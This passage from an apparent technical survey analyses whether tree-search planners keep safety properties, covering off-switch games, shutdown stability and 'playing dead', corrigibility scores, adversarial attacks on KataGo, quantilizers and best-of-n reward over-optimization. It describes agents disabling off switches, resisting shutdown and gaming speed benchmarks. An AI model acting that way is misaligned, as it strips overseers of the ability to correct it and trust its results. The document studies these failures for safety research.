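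A planner could account for catastrophes its simulations missed by using an upper confidence bound on expected cost. If a catastrophe costs 1,000 and none occurs in 800 simulations, its probability could still be as high as 0.37% at 95% confidence, which gives an expected cost of 3.7. But a planner that required the upper bound on expected cost to be below 0.5 would also reject harmless actions unless it could rule out a catastrophe by other means. Training a critic in advance, as in C-MCTS, allows many more simulations, and designers can deliberately create rare events if they know which ones to include.

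### Searching with a risk measure

Santos and colleagues apply Shah and colleagues' analysis, with its polynomial bonuses, to entropic risk. Instead of setting a limit, their planner minimizes the entropic risk of the total cost. For a single decision with costs between −R and R, the error in the expected estimate after n simulations is of order

e^(2βR)/√n.

The estimate averages e^(βZ), whose largest possible value is e^(2βR) times its smallest, so a few high-cost outcomes can dominate the average. With R = 1, offsetting this factor takes e^(4β) times as many simulations as when β is close to 0. That is 55 times as many for β = 1, about 490 million times as many for β = 5 and 10^43 times as many for β = 25. In a tree, the error depends on n in the same way, but its other constants also grow with β.

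In experiments by Santos and colleagues, a robot packed groceries with 5,000 simulations. Raising β from 1 to 25 reduced the number of accidents in 500 episodes from 40 to 7. With a competing planner that has no proved guarantee, the number fell from 40 to 5. Santos and colleagues used a small exploration constant instead of the one in their theorem, so the theorem does not cover these results.

Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, put a limit on CVaR and claim guarantees for both safety and regret at a finite budget. Their planner, CVaR-MCTS, combines UCT with a price on estimated CVaR that it adjusts during the search. If the estimated CVaR is within the limit, the safety theorem states that the true CVaR exceeds it by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once every internal node has at least

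4 ln(2K/δ)/((1 − α)²ε²)

visits, where K is the number of cost limits. For one limit on the worst 10% of outcomes, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 148,000 visits per node. For the worst 1%, it is 14.8 million. The proof treats the number of samples and the length of the horizon as the same quantity. At best, the formula applies to independent simulations of a fixed policy.

The regret theorem bounds cumulative regret after T simulations by c√(T ln T), where c grows linearly with the horizon and the number of limits. Its proof treats interior nodes as stationary bandits. It compares each action's average return with the return from acting optimally afterwards, and applies a concentration inequality for independent samples with a fixed mean. As in UCT, the returns are not independent and their mean changes, because the search below each node is still learning.

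The D-chain with every cost set to zero is a counterexample. The price stays at zero, so CVaR-MCTS behaves like UCT. With 16 steps, UCT needs at least 10^7537 simulations to find the best payoff, and until then each simulation loses at least 1/16. After 10^12 simulations, the regret is at least 6 × 10^10. For the bound to allow this much regret, c would have to be about 12,000, and after 10^100 simulations it would have to be about 10^47.

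W-MCTS, a second version of the planner, adds a safety margin proportional to a constant ε₀. Zhang and colleagues state that it meets the limit with probability at least

1 − 2/T² − 2e^(−2ε₀²).

The suggested setting for keeping the regret low is ε₀ = √(ln T/T). At T = 1,000, this makes the stated probability −0.97, so the guarantee is vacuous.

The experiments compared both planners with ordinary MCTS on four simulated driving tasks with 20 steps and a CVaR limit of 4, or 0.2 per step. W-MCTS had the lowest CVaR, between 0.24 and 0.27, while ordinary MCTS had about 0.7. If these values are totals for an episode, even ordinary MCTS was well within the limit of 4. If they are averages per step, no planner met the limit of 0.2. Either way, the results show a large reduction in risk, but not that the new planners meet a limit that ordinary search exceeds.

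### Testing whether a value reaches a limit

Sometimes a planner only has to determine whether a value is above or below a limit. *An Efficient Algorithm for Thresholding Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Nameki, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for a fixed tree whose internal nodes take the maximum or minimum of their children's values. Only the leaves are random, and each gives independent samples with a fixed mean. Because the means are fixed, the samples don't have the drift that undermines proofs about UCT.

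Their algorithm stops once the evidence is strong enough to keep the chance of a wrong answer below δ. For small δ, the expected number of samples is close to ln(1/δ)/d, which no method with the same guarantee can improve on. When the root's value is above the limit θ, d follows from these rules:

- At a leaf with mean μ ≥ θ, d is the KL divergence between reward distributions with means μ and θ. At a leaf below θ, it is 0.
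- At a maximum node, d is the largest value among the children.
- At a minimum node, d is 1/Σ(1/dᵢ) over the children, or 0 if any child has d = 0.

Suppose the root takes the maximum of two minimum nodes and θ = 0.5. The leaves return 1 or 0, with means of 0.7 and 0.8 under the first node and 0.9 and 0.3 under the second. The first node's leaves have d = 0.082 and 0.193, which combine to 0.058. The second node has d = 0 because its leaf with mean 0.3 is below θ. For δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 52 samples, with 70% at the leaf with mean 0.7, 30% at the leaf with mean 0.8 and none under the second node.

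A single leaf can represent a failure probability. If the true failure rate is 0.1% and the limit is 1%, the formula gives about 445 samples at δ = 0.05. This number grows rapidly as the true rate approaches the limit. The theory does not cover random transitions inside the tree, and it gives no guarantee for an agent that must act before the test stops.

### Shielding

A shield works separately from the search, checking each action and blocking it if it could lead to failure. Designers can compute the shield in advance. They start with all the states that are not failures, then repeatedly remove every state in which every available action could lead outside the remaining set. Once they can remove no more states, the shield permits only actions whose possible outcomes all stay in the set.

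Suppose a robot stands on a ledge with positions 1, 2 and 3, and a drop at 0. A step left moves it one or two positions, and at position 1 the ground may collapse whatever the robot does. The safe set therefore excludes position 1 but includes 2 and 3, because the robot can stay where it is. A step left from position 3 cannot cause an immediate fall, but the shield blocks it because it might take the robot to position 1.

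This protection does not depend on the number of simulations. If the search misses a danger, the shield still blocks the action. It is best to apply the shield inside the simulations too, since otherwise the search may rely on actions the agent cannot take.

The guarantee requires that

- the agent starts in the safe set and can tell which state it is in;
- the designers have identified every failure state;
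- the model includes every outcome that can really occur.

The model used to compute a shield does not need exact probabilities. In Parthasarathy and colleagues' windy grid, a shield would work equally well whether the wind blew 25% or 30% of the time, but a shield built from the simulator without wind could let the agent walk directly above an unsafe square. Computing a shield also requires a list of states, so in large problems designers have to group states, and each group must include every outcome possible for any of its members.

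If every action carries some risk, an absolute shield blocks them all. A probabilistic shield permits actions whose chance of failure is below a threshold, but this requires accurate probabilities. The risks also accumulate, so with a limit of 0.1% per action, the chance of failure over 100 actions can reach 9.5%.

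## Which safety properties survive the move from exact planning to search

A shield works at any search budget because it doesn't depend on what the planner chooses. Many other safety results concern an ideal agent. They prove that the optimal policy has some property P, such as leaving its off switch alone. A real agent runs a search, whose policy is at best ε-optimal and at practical budgets often has no guarantee that strong. Whether P survives depends on what P is about:

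| What P is about | Example | When a search keeps P |
|---|---|---|
| expected value of the planner's own objective | the user gains at least 4.5 on average | if the optimal value exceeds the threshold by at least ε |
| which action the agent takes | the agent leaves its off switch on | if every violating action is worse than the best one by more than the search's error |
| a rule outside the planner | the agent never runs a forbidden command | at any budget, if the rule covers the case |

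A near-optimal planner is sure to keep an exact planner's guarantee only if the guarantee concerns the quantity being maximized and leaves enough margin for the planner's error. Suppose the planner maximizes the user's expected gain, and the optimal policy achieves 5. A 0.1-optimal policy achieves at least 4.9, so a guarantee of at least 4.5 still holds. Guarantees about other quantities can fail. If action A has a reward of 1 and does no harm, while action B has a reward of 0.99 and does great harm, an exact planner that maximizes reward takes A, but a 0.01-optimal planner may take B.

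If P is a property about actions, let g be the smallest loss in value from violating it. A planner whose loss is always below g never violates P. But search is random, and most guarantees limit only its average loss. If that average is at most ε, the chance of a violation is at most ε/g, because every violation loses at least g. With g = 0.03, an average loss of 0.01 still allows violations up to a third of the time.

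### Nearly equal value, very different conduct

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the best possible total is 100. One policy earns 1 at every step. Another does the same unless a certain signal appears at the first step, which happens with probability 0.0001. After the signal, it earns 0 forever. Its expected loss is 0.0001 × 99, or just under 0.01. The second policy is therefore 0.01-optimal, although it behaves as badly as possible after the signal.

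Bad conduct can also come late. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that can replace their own policy. If such an agent is ε-optimal at the start, its expected loss from step t onwards can be as large as

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this reaches the maximum of 10 at step 45. From then on the agent can act as badly as possible, because discounting makes the loss small when measured from the first step. A self-modifying agent can deteriorate this way because it may hand its later decisions to a policy that is no longer ε-optimal. An agent that searches afresh at every step with the same accuracy does not have this problem.

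Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that the option to self-modify does not harm an exact planner that judges possible futures by its current objective. Tětek and colleagues show that the loss stays small when the planner's knowledge is slightly wrong. If its reward function is off by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.9, it loses at most 0.2, and the loss does not grow with time.

A safety theorem can allow for imperfect planning by covering every near-optimal policy instead of only the best one. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) does this for shutdown, defining a problem as safe if every ε-optimal policy reaches a shutdown state within N steps on average. Suppose shutting down earns 1, waiting earns 0 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A policy that waits with probability q at each step then has a value of (1−q)/(1−0.9q). If ε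 = 0.1, every ε-optimal policy of this kind shuts down within about 2.1 steps on average. The limit rises to 11 steps for ε = 0.5, and there is no limit for ε = 1.

Gunter and colleagues prove that this kind of safety carries over to similar environments. If the new environment is close enough to the old one, every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down within N + 1 steps on average. The exception is when the new environment has a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave, which they call "playing dead". In their counterexample, every action that used to shut the agent down leads to this state instead. If escapes are rare enough, a search can miss them, just as it can miss a rare catastrophe. They acknowledge that their definition allows an agent to resist shutdown for a while, as long as it shuts down eventually.

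### How accurate a search must be to leave the off switch on

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a robot that is unsure whether an action is good for a human. It can act at once, which bypasses the off switch. It can switch itself off, for a value of 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the human then allows it or switches the robot off. If the action's value to the human is U and the human always decides correctly, waiting is better than the robot's next-best option by

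Δ = min{ E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)] }.

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, so an exact planner defers.

Suppose U is +1 with probability 0.97 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94. Deferring is worth 0.97, because the human blocks the bad case. The gap is 0.03, so a planner that estimates both values is sure to defer only if each estimate is off by less than 0.015. For payoffs between −1 and 1, by the standard concentration inequality, the chance of a larger error after n samples is at most 2e^(−0.0001125n). Under this bound, making both estimates accurate enough with 95% confidence takes about 39,000 samples per option. If a planner's value guarantee allows an error above 0.03, the planner could disable the switch every time and still meet the guarantee.

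The figure of 39,000 allows for any distribution of payoffs in that range. For this one, about 440 independent samples of each option are enough to choose correctly 95% of the time. With only 25 of each, acting looks better 26% of the time and the two options tie 27% of the time. The planner needs fewer samples if it tests both options on the same sampled cases. Deferring then never looks worse than acting, since the human blocks only bad cases, and it looks better as soon as one bad case appears. With 99 samples, there is a 95% chance of at least one bad case.

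As the robot becomes surer that the action is good, the gap shrinks and all three numbers grow:

| Chance that the action is bad | Gap | Samples per option, any payoffs | Samples per option, these payoffs | Shared cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.03 | 39,000 | 440 | 99 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 351,000 | 1,340 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 35 million | 13,500 | 2,995 |

The gap can shrink much faster than this when the robot's belief about U is a bell curve, a case Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model. If the mean is 1, the gap is 0.083 at a standard deviation of 1, 0.0042 at 0.5 and 0.0000018 at 0.25. A robot that learns more about what the human wants therefore needs a more accurate search to keep deferring.

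Human error also narrows the gap. If the human blocks every bad case but also a share q of the good ones, deferring is worth 0.97(1 − q). An exact planner disables the switch when q exceeds 3.1%. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, a robot leaves its switch on only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many states, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between acting and asking. Repetition makes perfect deference harder. An agent that defers correctly 95% of the time, independently at each decision, has only a 0.6% chance of doing so 100 times in a row. Making all 100 decisions correct with 95% confidence takes about 80,000 samples per option each time, roughly twice as many as for one decision. (These figures assume independent samples, which a search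 tree does not provide.)

### Designing a larger gap

Designers can widen the gap by rewarding deference directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent separate scores for deferring, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The agent maximizes their weighted sum, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅. If the weights are far enough apart, an exact planner always defers.

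Nayebi also covers imperfect planners. In a single decision, the chance that the agent fails to defer, lies or has an irreversible effect is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model),

where ε_ctrl is the planner's loss and ε_model is the largest error in the learned total score. The gaps are

- Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅,
- Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅,
- Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅,

where B is the largest possible task reward and c is the size of the penalty for an irreversible effect. The bound has the same form as ε/g.

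With weights of 120, 90, 60, 40 and 1, B = 1 and c = 0.1, the gaps are 78, 78 and 2, so nearly all of the bound comes from the last gap. Keeping the failure probability below 1% requires a combined error of at most 0.019. The total score can vary by 492, so the agent must be accurate to within 0.004% of that range. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't help, because the range grows as much as the gaps. The planner needs no samples for the deference score, which depends only on its own action, and this makes the accuracy requirement easier to meet.

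Nayebi proves that accepting correction and benefiting the human on average are logically independent, so a guarantee of expected benefit does not guarantee deference. An agent that always defers can still do harm on average if the human makes bad decisions, and an agent can do good on average while ignoring the off switch.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

When an agent has to learn how its environment works, even an exact planner cannot guarantee safety without help. Kosoy (2019) gives a two-state example in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. Action a earns 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state that earns 0 forever, which Kosoy calls a trap. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in cannot try either action safely.

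Many regret bounds avoid this problem by assuming no traps. Let V⁰(s) be the best long-run average reward from state s. The weaker no-traps condition requires that no action lowers V⁰ in expectation. *Dimensional regret without resets* uses a stronger condition, under which no outcome of an action lowers V⁰. Suppose V⁰ is 0.5 in some state, and an action there leads with equal probability to earning 1 forever or 0 forever. That action satisfies the weaker condition but not the stronger one. Under the stronger condition, a search error can waste time but cannot lower the best long-run average reward the agent can still achieve.

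Kosoy instead allows traps and adds an advisor. The advisor never enters a trap and takes an optimal action with probability greater than p. The agent has N hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, and it works as follows:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the current belief and follow an optimal policy for it over a fixed interval.
2. Before each action, check all hypotheses that are still plausible. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take this action, let the advisor act instead.
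3. Update the belief, discard hypotheses that have become very unlikely, and draw again when the interval ends.

On a scale where the best possible value is at most 1, the regret is below

C (N⁶ ln N (1/p + K)(t + 1))^(1/4) × (1−γ)^(1/4),

where K is the number of actions, t measures the cost of recoverable mistakes and C is an unspecified constant. For ten hypotheses, four actions, p = 0.1 and t = 10, the first factor is 137 if C = 1. The bound is then informative only when the effective horizon is longer than about 350 million steps.

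The theorem assumes that the agent has an exactly optimal policy for each hypothesis. By the lemma that sparse sampling relies on, a search that loses up to β at every decision loses up to β/(1−γ) in total, which is β on Kosoy's scale, where values are multiplied by 1−γ. The planner should therefore add about β to the regret. This term doesn't shrink as γ approaches 1, so a longer horizon eventually stops helping unless the search also becomes more accurate. For example, β = 0.1 is 0.1% of the maximum unscaled value of 100 at γ = 0.99, but 0.001% of the maximum at γ = 0.9999.

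Protection against traps is more robust, because the check in step 2 works outside the planner. If a poor search proposes an action that leads into a trap, the check stops it as long as the true hypothesis is still plausible. But the limit on how often the agent delegates to the advisor can fail. In Kosoy's algorithm, delegating is informative because the advisor might take the proposed action, which would rule out some hypotheses. An inaccurate search could keep proposing an action that the advisor never takes under any hypothesis, so the agent would keep delegating without learning anything. One remedy is to let the search consider only actions that the advisor takes with probability above p under the sampled hypothesis.

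*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an algorithm either keeps asking a mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is learnable, both the regret and the rate of asking can fall to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to maximizing reward with infinitely many states, if the agent can transfer what it learns between similar states. The agent learns to act as the mentor would, so the guarantee doesn't depend on a planner. But it is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can do much better than an advisor who acts well only occasionally. The 2025 agent also learns slowly. With states in two dimensions, its regret over T steps grows as T^(5/6),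 so reducing the average regret tenfold takes a million times as many steps.

### An assistant trained with tree search

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied tree search to a large assistance game, in which a human and an assistant share a reward function that only the human knows. The assistant therefore benefits from watching the human and accepting corrections. The task was to build a house in Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. The method, which has the same name as the paper, extends AlphaZero with a network that also predicts the goal and the human's next action.

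A simulated human working alone completed 71% of each house with 200 building actions. The human and AssistanceZero together completed 80%, and the human took 158 actions. AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, while the best assistant trained with PPO, a standard method without search, built 7%. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed others like them.

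Search helped to produce a good policy during training, but turning it off afterwards made no difference to the network's performance. This is encouraging evidence that approximate planning can preserve responsiveness to correction. But corrections in this game help the assistant reach the shared goal, and it has no off switch to disable. The experiments therefore don't test whether the assistant would defer when its own estimates favoured acting.

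The objective can make an assistant unsafe however good the planner is. In one PPO variant, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own building actions. They warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may benefit from preventing the human from acting.

### Superhuman search with exploitable mistakes

An exact player of a two-player game never loses from a winning position, whatever the opponent does. A strong search program may lack this guarantee. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, an open-source Go program with AlphaZero-style search. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move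 before the capture.

More search helped, but slowly:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 50 games each, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Search reduces the effect of a wrong evaluation if it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture, but the adversary steers the game towards positions where the evaluation is wrong and the capture is still too far away. Average error is a poor measure of the error at such positions, so the guarantees for MCTS with a learned evaluator use the largest error at any leaf.

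A rule outside the planner worked against an earlier attack. The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early. Wang and colleagues added a rule that forbids KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the result, and this adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The rule did not stop the ring attack, which doesn't involve passing.

KataGo's developer then added ring positions to its training. The original adversary almost stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it won 47% of games against 4,096 simulations per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. They trained new adversaries against each:

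| Defence | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, first adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, second adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, second adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different network design (a vision transformer) | 65,536 | 78% |

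Eight times as much search almost eliminated losses to the second adversary, but 65,536 simulations were not enough against others, so a test with one attack can't establish a safe search budget. All the adversaries in the table used some form of the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games at 512 simulations.

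These results concern an opponent that can study a fixed program and train against it. They do not show how often such mistakes occur in ordinary play, where KataGo is far stronger than any human. But high average strength does not guarantee a property that must hold against every opponent.

### Harmful plans that a search can miss

An optimal policy can also have harmful properties, and search may not preserve those either. Nayebi considers an agent with a single reward function and an action that sets every later reward to more than twice the normal maximum. An exact planner that weights future rewards heavily enough takes this action. A search with a small budget could miss it if reaching it took many correct choices in a row, as on the D-chain.

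Suppose the human who controls the off switch wrongly blocks 5% of good actions. Deferring to the human is then worth 0.92 and acting at once is worth 0.94, so an exact planner disables the switch. A search with 25 independent samples of each option would defer about 30% of the time. With 10,000 samples of each, it would almost never defer.

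## Whether a small search budget restrains an agent

If a small search can miss a harmful plan, a small budget might itself be a safety measure. The argument runs as follows:

1. The agent's objective is an imperfect version of what people want.
2. Strong optimization finds the errors in the objective and exploits them.
3. A search with a small budget optimizes only weakly.
4. A small budget therefore makes the agent safer.

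The aim is mild optimization, which means pursuing an objective only to a limited degree, so that its errors do less damage.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, turn the first two premises into a theorem. In their model, an agent knows how its environment works and exactly maximizes a proxy for what its designer wants. Under their conditions, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information to make the proxy safe. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because serious harm takes skill. For example, a coding agent that made random changes to a power grid's software would rarely get one accepted. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting capabilities by the right amount makes outcomes both safe and valuable. Whether a search budget is such a limit depends on the third premise.

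### Quantilizers and best-of-n

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent with an exact limit on how strongly it optimizes. It needs a base distribution D over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one, and a fraction q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defines it in this way:

1. Rank the actions by the agent's objective.
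2. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together have probability q under D.
3. Draw one of them at random, in proportion to D.

With q = 1 the agent imitates D. As q approaches 0, it takes the best action that D ever takes.

Step 3 divides the probability of each kept action by q, so no action's probability can exceed D(a)/q. For any cost c(a) ≥ 0, the expected cost is therefore at most

Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × (expected cost under D).

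The designer does not need to know the cost for the limit to hold. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from Taylor's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the limits as 10 times the base cost for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. Suppose the base policy causes an accident with a cost of 1,000 once in 100,000 decisions, for an expected cost of 0.01. A 0.01-quantilizer's expected cost from accidents is then at most 1, however much its objective favours them. No method that meets this limit for every possible cost has a higher expected score on the objective. Any such method must keep each action's probability at or below D(a)/q, and the quantilizer gives the best actions as much probability as that allows.

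Best-of-n selection is a simple search that is common with language models. The model generates n responses, a trained reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. It can return response a only if a is among the n samples, which has probability

1 − (1 − D(a))ⁿ ≤ nD(a).

The expected cost is at most n times the base model's, by the same sum as before. This bound has the same form as a quantilizer's, with n in place of 1/q. But the designer fixes q, while n is the amount of computation, so ten times the computation makes the guarantee ten times weaker.

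An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has three possible responses. Two are common, with probability 0.49 each, true quality of 0.9 and 0.6, and proxy scores of 0.62 and 0.48. The third has probability 0.02 and a true quality of only 0.4, but the highest proxy score, 0.64. Best-of-n then gives:

| n | Chance of returning the rare response | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
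|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 50 | 64% | 0.633 | 0.582 |
| 200 | 98% | 0.640 | 0.409 |

Four samples are best, and 19 or more give a worse result than a single random response. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 returns the rare response 8% of the time and the best one otherwise, for an average quality of 0.86.

Both limits are much weaker over a series of decisions. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a harmful plan consists of five actions, each with a base probability of 1%. The base policy follows the plan once in 10 billion attempts, but an agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer to each step could follow it once in 100,000, or 10⁵ times as often. Choosing among 16 candidates at each step can make a ten-step plan up to 16¹⁰, or about 10¹², times as likely.

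### How PUCT's hold on the prior weakens

In PUCT, the network's prior plays the part of the base distribution. The visit counts approximate a compromise between high estimated value and closeness to the prior, and the weight on closeness is λ_N = c√N/(K + N) for K actions and N simulations. Take c = 1.25 and ten actions. One action has a prior of 0.1%, and because of an error in the objective, the search rates it 0.1 above the other nine, which are equal. Its target share of the visits is then:

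| Simulations | λ_N | Target share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.147 | 0.3% |
| 800 | 0.044 | 56% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 99% |

A 0.1-quantilizer would take the overrated action at most 1% of the time. PUCT has no such cap. Its target share of visits for an action is λ_N P(a)/(α − Q(a)), where α is larger than every action's value. Because the overrated action's value is at least 0.1 above those of the other nine, α − Q(a) is more than 0.1 for each of the nine, and together they get less than λ_N/0.1 of the visits. The overrated action gets the rest, however small its prior.

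These targets assume that the search already has an estimate of the action's value, but a low prior also delays the first visit. If the other actions are worth 0.5 and an untried action has a default value of 0, the search first tries the overrated action after about 160,000 simulations. A budget smaller than that protects against the action. Every later simulation goes to it, so it has about 84% of the visits after a million simulations.

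### Losing the restraint without a larger budget

Designers usually choose a search budget based on cost and speed, and they raise it when computing gets cheaper or a task matters more. Google DeepMind increased AlphaProof's search by a factor of 360 to solve more problems. In best-of-n sampling, multiplying n by 360 would raise the upper bound on expected harm by the same factor.

The restraint can also disappear at a fixed budget, because AlphaZero trains its network on the results of its searches. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* describes how training moves the prior towards the search's improved policy and the new prior then guides the next search. Suppose every search uses 50 simulations and each round of training sets the prior equal to the previous target share. In the example above, the overrated action's prior rises from 0.1% to 0.3% after one round,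 17% after five and 85% after ten. This requires something that makes the first searches try the action, such as the noise AlphaZero adds at the root. λ_N stays at 0.147 and keeps each search close to its current prior, but earlier searches have already moved that prior.

After such training, limiting the search may have no effect. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant performed equally well with its search turned off.

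A better heuristic can have a similar effect to a larger search budget. In a small game from Frankston and Howard, going left ends the game with a reward of 1, while going right leads to a second choice between −3 and 2. A planner that evaluates the second choice by averaging over a uniform prior estimates the value of going right as −0.5, so it goes left. With 1,003 simulations, their recursive search estimates that value as 1.98 and goes right 98.4% of the time. But if the prior already put 90% on the better second move, the estimate would be 1.5 without any search below that choice. If the reward of 2 were an error in the objective and going right were harmful, a good prior would lead the planner to the harmful plan just as a long search would. A good prior also shortens Levin tree search, whether or not the plan it leads to is harmful.

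An agent that searches narrowly can also exploit a faulty objective. *InferenceBench* (2026) tested AI agents on making language-model servers faster. The agents explored little, and 169 of 180 runs ended with the same serving software, vLLM. Some agents still built servers that satisfied the speed measurement but did not do the intended task.

### Measurements of over-optimization

Best-of-n makes the second premise easy to test, because researchers can vary n while keeping the reward model fixed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a substitute for human judgement. They trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on its comparisons of responses, then selected responses by proxy score. The true reward, measured by the large model, followed

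R = d(α − βd), with d = √KL and KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here KL is the divergence of the selected responses from the original model, and α and β are fitted constants. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000.

By this formula, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak were at n = 50, the reward would not return to its starting level until about n = 340,000, so the decline can be very slow. Reinforcement learning against the same proxies moved much further from the original model before the true reward peaked, so the same KL divergence can correspond to very different amounts of optimization. Penalizing KL divergence during training had about the same effect on the true reward as stopping early.

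Strong optimization can be harmless even when the proxy contains errors. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance, responses that score 3 above the mean have true rewards averaging 1.5 above the mean. Stronger selection then raises the true reward by less than it raises the score, but never lowers the true reward on average. Gao and colleagues point out that the decline they observed must have another cause, such as larger errors among unusual responses.

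Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward either moves in one direction as the number of samples n grows or has exactly one turning point. This claim is too strong. Suppose a response is good (quality 1) if its proxy score is between the 50th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th, and bad (quality 0) otherwise. The average quality is 0.49 with one sample, 0.92 with seven, 0.06 with 500 and 0.99 with 50,000, so it has two turning points. The claim holds if quality rises with the proxy score up to some point and falls beyond it. Without that assumption, tests at small n can't show what will happen at large n.

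In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of scores. Once n reached about 50, a softer selection rule gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. They also trained small proxy models on up to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong, and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some of these runs, the true reward rose and then fell. In others, the proxy was so poor that any selection made the responses worse.

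The fall can be severe. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, selected answers from a language model with 3 billion parameters. They compared ordinary best-of-N with a version that penalizes unusual answers. It trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and subtracts the prediction error from the score. These are the percentages of correct answers:

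| Task | Best-of-N, at its best | Best-of-N, N = 512 | With penalty, at its best | With penalty, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

The second network saw only answers to GSM8K problems in training, which may be why the penalty helped less on BigBench-Hard.

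A good reward model can make a very large N harmless. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models with N = 8,192. On GSM8K, selection with the smallest reward model reduced Phi-3-Mini's accuracy by 5.6% compared with no selection. The other three increased it by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1%.

Results are similar when a learned verifier guides the search step by step. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that such a search beat plain repeated sampling at small sample sizes but had lost its advantage by 16 samples. This weakness was worse on difficult problems and on those unlike the training data.

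### When too little search does harm

Unskilled behaviour is safe under the conditions that Marklund and colleagues describe, but many tasks do not meet those conditions. For example, a car approaching a bend needs competent steering to avoid an accident.

A small search can also miss a harm that the objective correctly accounts for, such as a rare catastrophe that never occurs in the simulations, in which case more search makes the agent safer.

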